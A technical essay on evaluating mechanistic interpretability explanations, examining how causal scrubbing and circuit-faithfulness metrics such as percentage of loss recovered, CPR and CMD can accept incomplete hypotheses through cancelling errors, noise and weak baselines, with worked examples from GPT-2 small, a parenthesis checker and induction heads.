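The second case comes from GPT-2 small, a trained language model that completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) traced this task, called indirect object identification, to a circuit of 26 attention heads, components that move information between positions in the text. Three "name mover heads" attend to the name that occurs only once and copy it to the output. Two "negative name mover heads", numbered 10.7 and 11.10, lower the score of the name they attend to. When the researchers replaced a negative head's direct contribution to the output with the one it makes on a sentence about three random people, the model's preference for the right name increased sharply.

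Wang and colleagues speculated that the negative heads help the model hedge and so avoid a very high loss when it is wrong. In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) later found that head 10.7 has one main role across the entire training distribution. If earlier components predict a token that has already appeared in the text, the head suppresses that prediction. This counteracts naive copying and improves the model's calibration, so its probabilities more closely match how often the predicted tokens actually occur.

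An example with invented numbers shows why training would favour such a head. Suppose copying a name is right 60% of the time in the training text. Without the head, the model gives the copied name a probability of 80% and the only alternative 20%. With the head, it gives them 60% and 40%.

| Text | Log loss without the head | Log loss with the head |
|---|---|---|
| Copying is right | 0.22 | 0.51 |
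| Copying is wrong | 1.61 | 0.92 |
| Training text (60% right) | 0.78 | 0.67 |

The head lowers the loss on the training text, but a researcher who studies indirect object identification uses only sentences in which copying is right, and there the head just does harm. If her hypothesis leaves the head out, scrubbing replaces its activation with one from another sentence. The head then suppresses some other name, and the loss can fall from 0.51 to about 0.22. Her hypothesis could also leave out a useful mechanism worth 0.29 nats and still get a perfect score, because the two changes in loss would cancel. Redwood Research warns that a researcher can overestimate what the heuristic contributes in this way and not notice that other parts of the network contribute too.

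Head 10.7 can also make a component look less important than it is. McDougall and colleagues point out that if researchers ablate a component that copies overconfidently, the head has nothing left to suppress, and this partly offsets the effect of the ablation.

Related tests of circuits have the same problem. For one type of ambiguous sentence, *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) reports a circuit in the small model Pythia-70m with a faithfulness of 3.48. A value of 1 would mean that the circuit performs like the full model, so the omitted components presumably held the full model back. The discrepancy is obvious in this case, but even a circuit with a value near 1 can lack important components, including ones that inhibit performance, as *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024) notes.

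A comment under Redwood Research's appendix gives an extreme version. A model computes sin(x) + sin(x) − sin(x), and a researcher finds only one of the three parts. Causal scrubbing would accept her explanation if the other two parts feed into the same node, because it would run both on the same random input and they would still cancel. This can happen even in a model that makes no errors. The failure is milder, though, because her explanation misses part of the mechanism but is right about every output.

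### Noise that shrinks when the program splits it up

The third case concerns noise, here meaning variation inside the model that has nothing to do with the correct answer. In Redwood Research's example, a model has to represent two features with one neuron. The features x1 and x2 are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, and the correct output is a·x1² + b·x2². The neuron can only square a mixture of the two:

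(c·x1 + d·x2)² + e = c²·x1² + d²·x2² + 2cd·x1x2 + e

The term 2cd·x1x2 is interference between the features. A hypothesis can treat it as unexplained error, so that the program takes its value from a random input. The errors then fall on different inputs but add about as much to the loss on average. This is the intended result, because the original model's loss includes these errors too. But if the researcher writes the term as two halves, cd·x1x2 + cd·x1x2, and the program draws each from a different input, the halves no longer vary together, and the variance of their sum falls from 4c²d² to 2c²d².

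When two noise terms each have variance s² and their correlation is r, their sum has variance 2s²(1 + r). If the program samples them separately, the variance of the sum is 2s². Under squared loss, noise unrelated to the label adds its variance to the loss, so separate sampling lowers the loss by 2s²r. If r is negative, the terms partly cancel in the original model, and separate sampling raises the loss.

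This reduction in loss can offset the increase caused by leaving a mechanism out of the hypothesis. In the earlier model with a constant offset, the omission was detectable because ignoring a last number of −1 or +1 raised the squared loss by 2. Now suppose the model has two noise terms instead of the offset, each with variance 2 and with a correlation of 0.5 between them. One comes from the component that carries the first digit, and the other from the component that carries the sum of the remaining digits. The hypothesis describes both components correctly but again leaves out the last number.

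| Run | Loss from noise | Loss from ignoring the last number | Total squared loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Scrubbed, noise terms drawn separately | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| Scrubbed, noise terms drawn together | 6 | 2 | 8 |

The program draws the two components from different inputs, which gives the second row. The false hypothesis therefore gets a perfect score even under squared loss.

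Redwood Research cites an experiment on its parenthesis checker as a real example of the effect. One attention head supposedly checks whether every opening parenthesis is closed later. To test a detailed account of this, the program drew the head's input at each position from a separate string. These strings only had to agree on whether more parentheses open than close from that position onwards. Some strings meet this condition at a position but still carry a signal there that they are unbalanced. With up to 40 positions, the program was likely to pick up at least one such signal, which could be enough to flip the model's answer.

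The researchers then made the hypothesis more specific by splitting the input at each position into parts and drawing the parts from different strings. This should have made the test harder to pass, but the loss went down:

| Strings mixed at each position | Scrubbed loss |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.97 |
| 2 | 0.81 |
| 4 | 0.69 |

The extra mixing had diluted the misleading signals, and the researchers did not consider the improvement legitimate. The original model's loss was only 0.0003, so it had almost no errors to remove. The mixing instead removed errors that scrubbing had introduced.

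### How much damage can a gain hide?

If a loss cannot go below 0, scrubbing can improve a run by at most the original loss on its reference input. Averaged over all runs, the gains therefore cannot exceed the model's original loss. When the average doesn't move, the damage on some runs equals the gains on others, so

hidden damage ≤ original loss

Removing the parenthesis checker's mistakes could therefore have hidden a gap of at most 0.0003. Diluted noise could improve a bad score on that model, but it could not have produced a perfect score for a hypothesis whose swaps do serious damage.

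A model can also score below the maximum without giving wrong answers. In the guessing game, a perfect player would score 6 points on average, while the model scores 0.25. Nearly all the gain from scrubbing comes from HARD inputs, where the model makes no mistakes because it never answers.

Wang and colleagues found a similar pattern in GPT-2 small, which gives the right name a higher probability than the wrong one 99.3% of the time but gives it an average probability of only 49%. Its average log loss must then be at least −ln 0.49, or about 0.71 nats. Scrubbing can correct at most 0.7% of the choices between the two names, but it has far more room to lower the log loss. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports an accuracy of 79.7% for the same model and task, perhaps because it counts an answer as right only if the correct name is more probable than every other token.

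Many studies of this task measure the logit difference, which is the gap between the model's raw scores for the two names. The logit difference has no upper limit, so the limit above does not apply, and even a model that always chooses the right name can improve on this measure.

### Explanations that later detail can overturn

Redwood Research attributes these failures to hypotheses that aren't detailed enough, and doesn't consider the failures unique to causal scrubbing. In its view, each hypothesis leaves out some correlation in the model, and including it would make the scrubbed model perform worse. Such omissions are to be expected if explanations of neural networks are defeasible, meaning that details added later can overturn them. Chan and colleagues therefore describe causal scrubbing as a way to evaluate particular considerations, not as a fully valid method.

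In each example, someone can overturn the argument by adding a detail that the hypothesis left out. If they add to the hash hypothesis that the mode matters to the model's output, the program can swap HARD inputs only for other HARD inputs, and the average falls from 2.625 back to 0.25. In the noise example, if they specify that the two noise terms belong together, the loss rises from 6 to 8, which exposes the missing last number. Likewise, adding the negative head to an explanation of name copying restores the harm the head does, and the higher loss reveals the missing mechanism.

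This is a reasonable account of why a pass is provisional, but it doesn't help a researcher decide whether to believe a particular pass. The noise example had a perfect average score until someone mentioned the correlation, so the score gave no sign of a problem. Redwood Research thinks an adversary who tries to add details like the correlation could probably solve this problem.

The problem is more serious if a program searches for explanations automatically, which is one of the uses Redwood Research had in mind. A person is unlikely to write a hypothesis whose gains happen to match its omissions, but a search that rewards agreement with the original average does not penalize such a hypothesis.

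## What does "percentage of loss recovered" mean for a weak model?

Researchers usually report how closely a scrubbed model's average loss matches the original model's as a percentage of loss recovered. The same percentage can mean very different things, depending on how good the original model is and the baseline it is compared with.

### The formula

Redwood Research calculates the percentage as follows:

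percentage of loss recovered = 100% × (randomised baseline − scrubbed loss) / (randomised baseline − original loss)

The randomised baseline is the model's loss with shuffled labels. If the baseline is 6 and the original loss is 2, a scrubbed loss of 3 means the percentage of loss recovered is (6 − 3)/(6 − 2) = 75%.

Each end of the scale corresponds to a trivial hypothesis. The hypothesis that the output is unrelated to the input scores 0%, because it lets the program swap any output for any other, which amounts to shuffling the labels. Redwood chose this end point because it wanted to explain why the model makes its guesses, and a researcher with no explanation could still propose this hypothesis. The hypothesis that everything in the model matters scores 100%.

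Redwood warns that the percentage isn't very meaningful as a fraction and can fall below 0% or exceed 100%. In the example above, a scrubbed loss of 1 gives 125% and a scrubbed loss of 7 gives −25%. Since the hypothesis predicts that scrubbing leaves the average loss unchanged, 125% is as much evidence against it as 75%.

Some models can score much further above 100% than others. If the loss cannot fall below 0, the highest possible score is the baseline loss divided by the gap between the baseline and the original loss. For Redwood's parenthesis checker, which makes almost no errors, this is barely over 100%. For a classifier that gets 60% of evenly split yes-or-no questions right, with error rate as the loss, it is 0.5/0.1 = 500%. Scrubbing can therefore add hundreds of percentage points to a weak model's score by removing its mistakes.

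### What happens when the gap is small

As the original loss approaches the baseline, the denominator shrinks, so the same change in loss moves the percentage recovered by more points. If scrubbing raises the error rate by 0.05, the percentage recovered falls by 11 points for a 95% accurate classifier and by 50 points for a 60% accurate one.

A gap in the explanation tends to raise a weak model's loss by less, and dividing by a small number can't correct for this when the differences cancel out. If the loss doesn't change, the score is 100% whatever the denominator. For the model that adds a constant offset to a sum, the false hypothesis scores about 83% with no offset, 90% with an offset of 1 and 100% with an offset of 2.

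The percentage recovered also varies more by chance when the model is weaker. Suppose a hypothesis is true, the labels are evenly split, and we know the original loss and the baseline exactly. The scrubbed loss still varies because the program draws its inputs at random. The table gives the standard error (the typical size of this variation) for 2,000 scrubbed runs, the number Redwood used for the parenthesis checker.

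| Accuracy of the original model | Gap between baseline and original loss | Standard error with 2,000 runs | Runs needed for a standard error of 1 point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.45 | 1.1 points | about 2,300 |
| 80% | 0.30 | 3 points | about 18,000 |
| 60% | 0.10 | 11 points | 240,000 |
| 52% | 0.02 | 56 points | about 6.2 million |

For the 60% accurate model, a true hypothesis could easily score 85% or 115%. More runs solve this, but only if the researcher also measures the baseline and the original loss precisely, because an error in either makes the denominator wrong.

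In the XOR example, the original loss and the baseline are both 0.5, so a scrubbed loss of 0.5 gives 0/0. Scheurer and colleagues reported 100%, which is a natural way to describe an unchanged loss, but the formula is undefined there. A tiny sampling error could change the score greatly. If the shuffled labels had given a baseline of 0.505, a scrubbed loss of 0.50 would score 100% and the measured loss of 0.51 would score −100%.

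The scale reverses for a model that does worse than the shuffled-label baseline, so that a higher scrubbed loss gives a higher score. If the model's original loss is 0.6 and the baseline is 0.5, scrubbing that lowers the loss to 0.55 gives a score of 50%.

### The parenthesis checker and a constant guess

The parenthesis checker's scores are hard to interpret even though it has none of these problems. Its original loss is 0.0003 and its randomised baseline is 4.30, so the denominator is large.

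The scores come from testing three claims:

- Claim 1: three attention heads pass the important information to the output. Two of them check that the string has equally many opening and closing parentheses and starts with an opening one. The third checks that every opening parenthesis is closed later.
- Claim 2: the first two heads rely on the first position in the string, where an earlier head has recorded the proportion of opening parentheses.
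- Claim 3: the third head relies on a separate check at each position.

Only 26% of the strings in the dataset are balanced. One of the researchers later pointed out in a comment that a predictor could ignore the string, always give "balanced" a probability of 26%, and have a loss of only

−0.26 × ln 0.26 − 0.74 × ln 0.74 = 0.573

The scrubbed model with all three claims has a loss of 1.22, more than twice the constant guess's loss of 0.573. On Redwood's scale, the constant guess recovers (4.30 − 0.573)/(4.30 − 0.0003), or about 87%, of the loss. The last column of the table shows the scores when 0% is set at the constant guess instead.

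| Model | Loss | Accuracy | Recovered, from shuffled labels | Recovered, from a constant guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.0003 | 99.99% | 100% | 100% |
| Scrubbed, claim 1 | 0.30 | 91% | 93% | 48% |
| Scrubbed, claims 1 and 2 | 0.53 | 87% | 88% | 8% |
| Constant guess | 0.573 | 74% | 87% | 0% |
| Scrubbed, claims 1 and 3 | 0.68 | 88% | 84% | −19% |
| Scrubbed, claims 1, 2 and 3 | 1.22 | 82% | 72% | −113% |
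| Shuffled labels | 4.30 | 61% | 0% | −651% |

A constant guess scores so well because the shuffled checker is extremely confident even when it is wrong. It is wrong on about 39% of strings, and its average loss of 4.30 implies a loss of about 11 nats on each of them, or a probability of less than 1 in 10,000 for the right answer. Redwood acknowledges in an appendix that the randomised baseline is worse than a calibrated guess with no information.

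The researcher who made the comparison still thought the 72% result was meaningful. Scrubbing leaves the model about as confident as before, so its mistakes add a lot to the loss. A constant guess avoids such large losses because it never gives any answer a high probability. The researcher expected the scrubbed model to do much better than the constant guess if someone adjusted its confidence to match its new accuracy.

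The accuracy figures indicate that the scrubbed model retains information about the strings. It is right on 82% of them, compared with 74% for always answering "unbalanced". If we keep its answers but give each one a probability of 82%, the loss falls from 1.22 to 0.47, below that of the constant guess. Another commenter thought that nobody else should be expected to care about scores worse than a constant guess without a very thorough justification.

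Other results from the same experiments also make 88% look less impressive. In a first version of claim 1, the two heads only compared the number of opening and closing parentheses. This version already scored 88%, and the researchers remarked that they would not have known from the score alone to look for the missing check on the first parenthesis. Claim 2 relies on an earlier head that records the proportion of opening parentheses. When the researchers replaced that head's output with its output on a random string, the score fell only from 88% to 84%.

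An average score can also hide a failure on one kind of input. An early version of claim 3 scored 77%, but the scrubbed model's loss on balanced strings was 3.61, which means it typically assigned the right answer a probability of under 3%. The overall score was still high because most strings are unbalanced.

The researchers concluded that scores are not obviously good or bad, only better or worse than other scores. The blog post *interpretability science* similarly says that to interpret any single number of this kind, we need a reference to compare it with and some idea of how the measure is distributed. The 84% for the randomised head is one such reference, and it makes the 88% much more informative.

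### What a constant guess scores on a weak model

The parenthesis checker's predictions are confident and nearly always right. A weak model's predictions may be cautious or overconfident, which changes what a given percentage means. In the invented examples below, the labels are evenly split, so always guessing 50% gives a loss of ln 2, or 0.693.

| Model | Original loss | Randomised baseline | Score of a constant guess |
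|---|---|---|---|
| 99% accurate, gives its answers a probability of 99% | 0.056 | 2.31 | 72% |
| 60% accurate, gives its answers a probability of 60% | 0.673 | 0.714 | 50% |
| 70% accurate, gives its answers a probability of 99% | 1.39 | 2.31 | 176% |

The third model knows something about the task, but its loss is twice that of a predictor that knows nothing. Scrubbing can therefore improve its score just by making it less confident. Suppose a false hypothesis destroys most of what the model knows, so that its accuracy falls from 70% to 55%, but the swaps also reduce its confidence from 99% to 95%. The scrubbed loss is then

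−0.55 × ln 0.95 − 0.45 × ln 0.05 = 1.38

and the score is 101%. The model has lost three quarters of its advantage over chance, and the percentage suggests that the explanation is almost exactly right.

Scrubbing doesn't usually make a model's predictions less confident, because the activations come from real inputs. But it can when the program draws several terms of a sum from different inputs, as it did with the parenthesis checker. Researchers studying an overconfident model should therefore report its accuracy alongside the percentage of loss recovered.

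Using the loss of a constant guess as the baseline would not solve the problem. The third model's loss is already higher than that baseline, so a higher percentage recovered would mean a higher loss. For the second model, the gap between the baseline and the model's loss would shrink from 0.041 to 0.020, so the same sampling error would shift the percentage about twice as much.

### Induction heads and a different zero

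Redwood's other experiment used a baseline specific to the components under study. It tested a small language model with two layers of eight attention heads, two of which appeared to be induction heads. When a text mentions "Dursley" and later breaks off after "Durs", an induction head finds the earlier occurrence and predicts "ley".

The researchers tested the model on web text, but only at tokens after which this kind of copying tends to help. The model's loss there was 0.160 nats. When they replaced the outputs of the two induction heads with their outputs on other texts, the loss rose to 0.213. They defined 0.213 as 0% recovered and 0.160 as 100%, so each percentage is a share of this 0.053-nat gap, and one percentage point equals about 0.0005 nats.

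The gap is so small that chance differences could easily obscure the results. The researchers reduced this risk by pairing each text with one replacement text and using the same pairs in every experiment. An unusually harmful replacement then affects the scores of all the hypotheses, so comparisons between them are more reliable.

An attention head compares a query at the current position with keys at earlier positions to determine which position to attend to, then copies a value from that position. According to the simple hypothesis, the query and value each depend only on the token at their own position, and the key depends only on the token just before its position. The researchers tested the claims about the query, key and value separately, then all three together.

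| Hypothesis | Queries | Keys | Values | All together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple hypothesis | 51% | 79% | 90% | 35% |
| Also includes the average effect of the other first-layer heads | 76% | 86% | 97% | 62% |
| Queries and keys also use the last three tokens | 87% | 91% | 97% | 76% |
| Several first-layer heads left intact for queries and keys | 98% | 97% | 97% | 91% |
| Queries use a simple rule for three of those heads instead | 97% | 91% | 97% | 86% |
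| Also allows for exceptions in the head that looks one token back | 97% | 94% | 97% | 89% |

The highest score was 91%, but the researchers weren't satisfied with that hypothesis because it leaves much of the first layer unexplained. They preferred the more specific hypotheses that scored 86% and 89%, although the percentage doesn't measure how specific a hypothesis is.

The 35% score shows that the simple hypothesis misses most of what the induction heads contribute. With shuffled labels as the baseline, the same hypothesis would have looked excellent. Suppose that baseline were 10 nats, an invented but realistic figure for a language model choosing among tens of thousands of tokens. The simple hypothesis, with a scrubbed loss of about 0.194, would then score 99.7%, while replacing the induction heads' outputs entirely would score 99.5%.

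The 35% for induction heads and the 72% for the parenthesis checker do not show that Redwood understood the parenthesis checker better. The simple induction hypothesis raised the loss by 0.034 nats, while the full parenthesis hypothesis raised it by 1.22 nats, and the two percentages are measured from different baselines.

For a weak model, a baseline that removes only the components under study has the advantage of isolating their contribution. But if these components barely help on the test data, the gap between the baseline's loss and the model's loss is again small. If they hurt performance on that data, removing them lowers the loss, so a higher percentage recovered means a higher loss.

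### Doubts about the numbers

A few months after Redwood Research published its post, one author commented under it that his biggest regret was thinking he knew how to interpret the numbers. He no longer knew whether they were good or bad, or whether they meant that an explanation was basically wrong or mostly right but missing some minor factors.

He would have been inclined to accept an explanation that scored 95% as basically correct. Redwood's explanations scored lower, so he considered them partially correct. That left open how to measure partial correctness and how much of it is enough. He thought the explanations could plausibly be good enough already for use in AI alignment, or so incomplete that they were useless.

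Even his intuition about 95% depends on the model. On the parenthesis checker, 95% corresponds to a loss of about 0.215, well below the loss of a constant guess. On the overconfident model above, a constant guess scores 176%, so we learn very little from a score of 95%.

The author suggested using the percentage to search for explanations, but judging each explanation by what people can do with it, such as constructing inputs that fool the model or telling apart the mechanisms the model uses. He compared this to training language models, where developers minimise the loss on web text but judge the model largely by whether it writes plausible text.

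In a later review of the work, Buck Shlegeris still called the metric by far the most reasonable one. He thought low scores had discouraged other researchers from adopting it, and that the explanations looked bad because they really were unimpressive. The low scores also helped persuade his team to stop working on interpretability.

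## Should the scrubbed model be compared with the labels or with the original model?

Causal scrubbing computes the average loss of the scrubbed model and the original model against the labels, then checks whether the two losses match. It doesn't compare the models' outputs directly. Several readers asked why, and proposed measuring the output disagreement, which is the average distance between the two models' outputs. Redwood's researchers defended using the loss, though a commenter on the study by Scheurer and colleagues reported that the relevant section of Redwood's appendix was controversial even among its authors.

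### Sine and cosine

A commenter under Redwood Research's appendix imagined a network that has learned to output sin(x) almost perfectly. A researcher tests a hypothesis about it on an unusual subset of the data, where every label is 0, and the scrubbed model computes cos(x). Over a full period, sin²(x) and cos²(x) both average 0.5, so the squared loss is 0.5 before and after scrubbing and the hypothesis passes. But the average squared distance between the two models' outputs is 1, whereas a model that always outputs 0 would be only 0.5 from the original.

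The test in this example is weaker than the commenter suggested. Shuffling labels that are all 0 changes nothing, so the randomised baseline equals the original loss and the percentage of loss recovered is undefined (0/0). Every one-node hypothesis would leave the loss unchanged, including the hypothesis that the output does not depend on the input.

We can make the labels more informative by setting them to c × sin(x), with c between 0 and 1. The original model still computes sin(x), and the scrubbed model still computes cos(x).

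| c | Original loss | Scrubbed loss | Rise in loss | Squared output disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.625 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.005 | 0.905 | 0.9 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The commenter claimed that the two comparisons converge as the original loss goes to 0, and the table is consistent with this. When the original loss is 0, the original outputs match the labels, so the scrubbed loss equals the output disagreement. For absolute loss and 0-1 loss, the two differ by at most the original loss. Redwood's parenthesis checker is right on 99.99% of strings, and the version scrubbed with all three claims is right on 82%, so the scrubbed version must also agree with the original on about 82%. If the original model is 60% accurate, the scrubbed model's accuracy and its agreement with the original can differ by up to 40 percentage points.

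The commenter also noted a practical advantage. Comparing outputs requires no labels, so researchers can do it on any data that the model accepts.

### Comparing first or averaging first

A second commenter on the study by Scheurer and colleagues objected that causal scrubbing reduces each model to one number, its average distance from the labels, before comparing the models. The commenter thought this threw away most of the information and wanted to compare the outputs first and average afterwards. One option was to use the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. Another was to keep the original loss function but use the original model's outputs as the labels.

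Scheurer and colleagues agreed that the KL divergence would be an improvement, but thought that changes could still cancel out in the average. That worry seems misplaced if the divergence is between the outputs of the original and scrubbed models. KL divergence is never negative, so a change on one input cannot offset a change on another, and the average is 0 only if every output stays the same. The average can still be small, however, if scrubbing greatly changes the output on 1% of inputs and leaves the rest alone.

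The outputs need to be paired by input. Redwood Research considered comparing the full distribution of the metric's values before and after scrubbing, instead of only the averages, and decided against it. In the XOR example, that comparison would have shown no difference, because half of the errors are 0 and half are 1 both before and after scrubbing, but on different inputs.

### The metric sets the question

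A defender of the loss replied to the sine example that the choice of metric determines what a hypothesis has to explain. If the labels are all 0 and the metric is squared error, the hypothesis has to explain why the model does as badly as it does, and cos(x) does exactly as badly. A researcher who wants to know why the model predicts sin(x) should use a different metric, |sin(x) − model(x)|. The commenter answered that in a realistic case nobody knows in advance that the model computes sin(x), so nobody could choose that metric.

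However, the researcher doesn't need to know this. She can record the original model's output on every input and use it as the label, as the second commenter suggested. The scrubbing algorithm stays the same. The original loss is now 0 by construction, and the scrubbed loss is the output disagreement. Even a weak model makes no mistakes relative to these labels, so scrubbing can't remove any. The false hypothesis in the XOR example then scores 0% instead of 100%. For the model that adds a constant offset to a sum, a hypothesis that leaves out the last number scores about 83% with any offset or none.

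The defender is right that causal scrubbing can answer either question. But this doesn't justify comparing the scrubbed model with the task's labels by default, since many hypotheses are about what the model computes, not how well it performs the task.

### Does an explanation have to account for noise?

Redwood Research prefers to compare losses mainly because matching the model's outputs would require explaining noise. A network with random weights gives different outputs on different inputs, but it isn't doing anything interesting. An explanation that had to match those outputs would need to account for all of this variation. To match the loss, it is enough to say that the output is unrelated to the correct answer, which is a sensible explanation of why the network performs no better than chance.

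In a comment under the study by Scheurer and colleagues, another defender of the loss described a case closer to trained networks. Suppose a hypothesis describes the useful mechanism correctly but leaves out some interference between features that acts as random noise. The hypothesis would score badly on KL divergence. But the researcher may only want to know why the model does well on its validation data, so that she can predict whether it will do well elsewhere. Understanding the interference wouldn't help her with that. The same applies to a heuristic that is active on some inputs but has no effect on average performance.

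For squared loss and a hypothesis with one node, we can calculate what each comparison detects. As shown earlier, the squared loss rises by twice the covariance between output and label within groups of interchangeable inputs. For the output disagreement, the original output m(x) and the scrubbed output m(x′) are two independent draws from the outputs in the same group, so

E[(m(x) − m(x′))²] = 2 × the average variance of the output within a group

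The loss therefore detects only the variation that is correlated with the label, while the output disagreement detects all of it. For example, the earlier model returns z1 + 10 × z2 when the label is z1. A hypothesis that leaves out z2 doesn't change the loss but produces a squared output disagreement of 200.

Whether that hypothesis should pass depends on what leaving out z2 means. It could mean that the model doesn't use z2, which is false, or that the model's use of z2 doesn't help it predict the label, which is true. The formal hypothesis is the same in both cases. Comparing outputs tests the first claim, and comparing losses tests the second.

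The noise objection matters most for weak models, because an accurate model has little noise to explain. But an unchanged loss is also least informative for weak models.

### Noise that matters elsewhere

The second commenter disagreed that a good hypothesis may ignore such variation. Suppose a hypothesis implies that a network uses only the sign of some activation and not its size. If doubling the activation changes the outputs, the network also uses the size, and the hypothesis is wrong even if the average loss stays the same. The commenter worried that researchers could otherwise propose almost any hypothesis and dismiss the discrepancies as small random fluctuations.

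What looks like noise on one dataset can also be important on another. On new data, a heuristic that barely helped on the test data might be crucial, and a leftover memorised circuit that did no net harm might ruin the model's performance. The commenter expected this to be fairly common, since a very general solution contains many checks for exceptions that a narrow dataset doesn't need. A researcher who ignores these checks might wrongly conclude that the model has learned a narrow solution.

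The mistake can be large for the model that returns z1 + 10 × z2. On a second dataset where the label is also z1 + 10 × z2, a researcher who believes that the model returns z1 alone would predict a squared loss of 100, but the actual loss is 0.

This is a strong reply to the defender's own example, in which the explanation was meant to predict performance on new data. Neither side offered measurements, so we don't know how often the problem occurs. Comparing outputs also reveals only the mechanisms that affect the outputs on the data being tested. If the model has a check for exceptions that never activates on that data, both comparisons will miss it.

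Redwood's defender also argued that loss is meaningful in itself, while people rarely care about the distance to the original model's outputs. That is a good reason to care about the original model's loss. But nobody intends to use the scrubbed model, so its loss matters only as evidence about the original.

### Matching outputs is not enough either

The same defender pointed out that comparing outputs wouldn't solve the whole problem. For the earlier model that computes sin(x) + sin(x) − sin(x), an explanation with only one of the three terms can pass the output comparison too. The defender conceded that comparing outputs would produce fewer false acceptances. Any hypothesis that passes the output comparison exactly also passes the loss comparison, because unchanged outputs give an unchanged loss, but a hypothesis can pass the loss comparison even when scrubbing changes the outputs.

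No metric can expose the two missing terms if the program runs them on the same input. The researcher would need a more specific hypothesis that lets the program run them on different inputs.

Scheurer and colleagues describe a related limit using the sorting methods quicksort and mergesort, which are extensionally equivalent, meaning that they give the same output on every input. A hypothesis with a single node that sorts a list passes whichever method the model uses. A hypothesis can distinguish the two methods only if it breaks the sorting into steps.

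Agreement on a few inputs is even weaker evidence. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) points out that part of a model may compute a very different function from the whole model and match it only on the input being tested.

### What current benchmarks measure

Researchers who look for circuits face the same choice when they keep a small part of a model, ablate the rest, and measure how well the part performs. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) note in *MIB: A Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark* that studies had used "faithfulness" for two different goals. Some wanted to find the components that help a model do a task, and others wanted every component with a measurable effect, including those that hurt performance. The benchmark has a separate metric for each goal.

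Both metrics start from the same ratio:

f = (m(circuit) − m(empty circuit)) / (m(full model) − m(empty circuit))

Here m is the logit difference between the correct answer and the answer that would be correct on a paired, altered input. As with the percentage of loss recovered, 0 means that the circuit recovers nothing and 1 means that it matches the full model. The researchers calculate f for circuits of many sizes, from 0.1% of the model's connections to all of them, and summarise the resulting curve in two ways:

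- The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the curve. Higher is better.
- The circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and 1. The best value is 0.

If f is 1.5 over half the range of sizes and 0.5 over the other half, the CMD is 0.5 because it counts both deviations. The CPR is 1, which could be mistaken for a match between the circuits and the model.

The two goals can favour very different circuits. On indirect object identification in GPT-2 small, one method produced circuits with a CPR of 2.30, while a method trained to preserve the model's behaviour scored 0.97. The first ranks higher, although the second is much closer to the full model's performance. For the larger model Gemma-2 2B, Mueller and colleagues scored connections the same way for both metrics but selected them differently. They report a CPR of 3.20 when taking the connections with the highest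 scores, which favours helpful ones, and a CMD of 0.04 when taking those with the largest effects in either direction.

Later work, including *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025), has kept both metrics. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition based on the benchmark. One team did especially well on CMD and another had the highest CPR scores, and the organisers concluded that the best method seems to depend on the metric.

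Like the CPR, the CMD uses the logit difference for the correct answer, so it misses changes that leave this difference the same, such as a shift in probability among other words. Despite its name, it therefore does not measure output disagreement. If researchers average the logit difference over prompts before computing f, gains on some prompts can also cancel losses on others. The CMD does penalise a circuit for outperforming the model, unlike a one-sided comparison of performance, but so does causal scrubbing's comparison of average losses.

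The benchmark also mostly avoids weak models. Arad and colleagues restrict the competition to model-task pairs with at least 75% accuracy. In a separate part of the benchmark, which tests where a model represents particular concepts, Mueller and colleagues discard every example the model answers incorrectly. On the remaining examples, the model's answer matches the label, so comparing against either gives the same result.

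*Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) compares circuits with the model's own answers, separately for prompts the model gets right and prompts it gets wrong. The paper tests four circuits for indirect object identification in GPT-2 small. With mean ablation, the circuits gave the same answer as the model on 97.3% to 99.5% of the prompts it answered correctly, but on only 11.4% to 41.7% of those it got wrong. The circuit that Wang and colleagues found by hand recovered about 96% of the logit difference but reproduced only 15.2% of the model's errors.

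Programs had found the other three circuits by minimising the average KL divergence from the full model's outputs, so comparing with the original model did not ensure that the circuits reproduced the model's mistakes. This is probably partly because errors were rare and had little effect on the average. In one of the study's test sets, the model was wrong on 225 of 26,000 prompts. At that error rate, a circuit that matches 99.5% of the model's correct answers and 15.2% of its errors still agrees with it on 98.8% of all prompts. But rarity can't be the whole explanation, because Zhang and colleagues also found a gap on a set of science questions where the model was wrong on 38% of the examples used to find the circuit.

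### Matching the comparison to the claim

If a researcher claims that certain mechanisms account for a model's average performance on a dataset, she can compare losses. This lets her leave noise unexplained, but it doesn't show that the model ignores whatever she left out. If she claims that the model computes a particular function, she should compare its outputs before and after scrubbing, and report the results separately for inputs the model gets right and inputs it gets wrong. A claim about internal steps needs a hypothesis that specifies those steps, whichever comparison she uses.

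Most explanations of weak models are at least partly about what the model computes, so an unchanged loss is not enough to support them. If the loss stays the same but many outputs change, the hypothesis has left out something that affects the model's answers. The missing piece may be noise, or it may be a mechanism whose helpful and harmful effects happen to cancel on this dataset. Comparing the average losses of the original and scrubbed models cannot distinguish between these two cases.

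## What does a pass say about data on which the model fails?

The weak models discussed so far made their mistakes on the data used for the test. Often a model is accurate on the test data but makes mistakes elsewhere, such as when people start using it on a new type of input. A pass is then more reliable, though only for the test data, because cancellation needs errors that scrubbing can remove and the model makes few errors there.

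However, this applies only to the test data. Every replacement comes from that data, so a pass gives no direct information about other inputs. If the model works on the test data, a pass is strong evidence about its answers there, but not about why it fails elsewhere. A researcher who wants to explain the failure could test on the data where it occurs, but then cancellation is possible again.

### Two formulas that agree on positive numbers

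A hypothesis can pass on data where the model makes no errors and still describe the wrong mechanism. Scheurer and colleagues built a graph that takes two whole numbers between 1 and 9 and tests whether 1/x0 < 1/x1. Their hypothesis had a single node that tests whether x0 > x1. The larger of two positive numbers has the smaller reciprocal, so the two tests always give the same answer on this dataset (they are extensionally equivalent). With 10,000 resamples, the scrubbed loss was 0, even though the hypothesis leaves out the reciprocals.

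The authors consider the hypothesis technically correct but not specific enough, and they found this easy to overlook when one procedure seems obvious.

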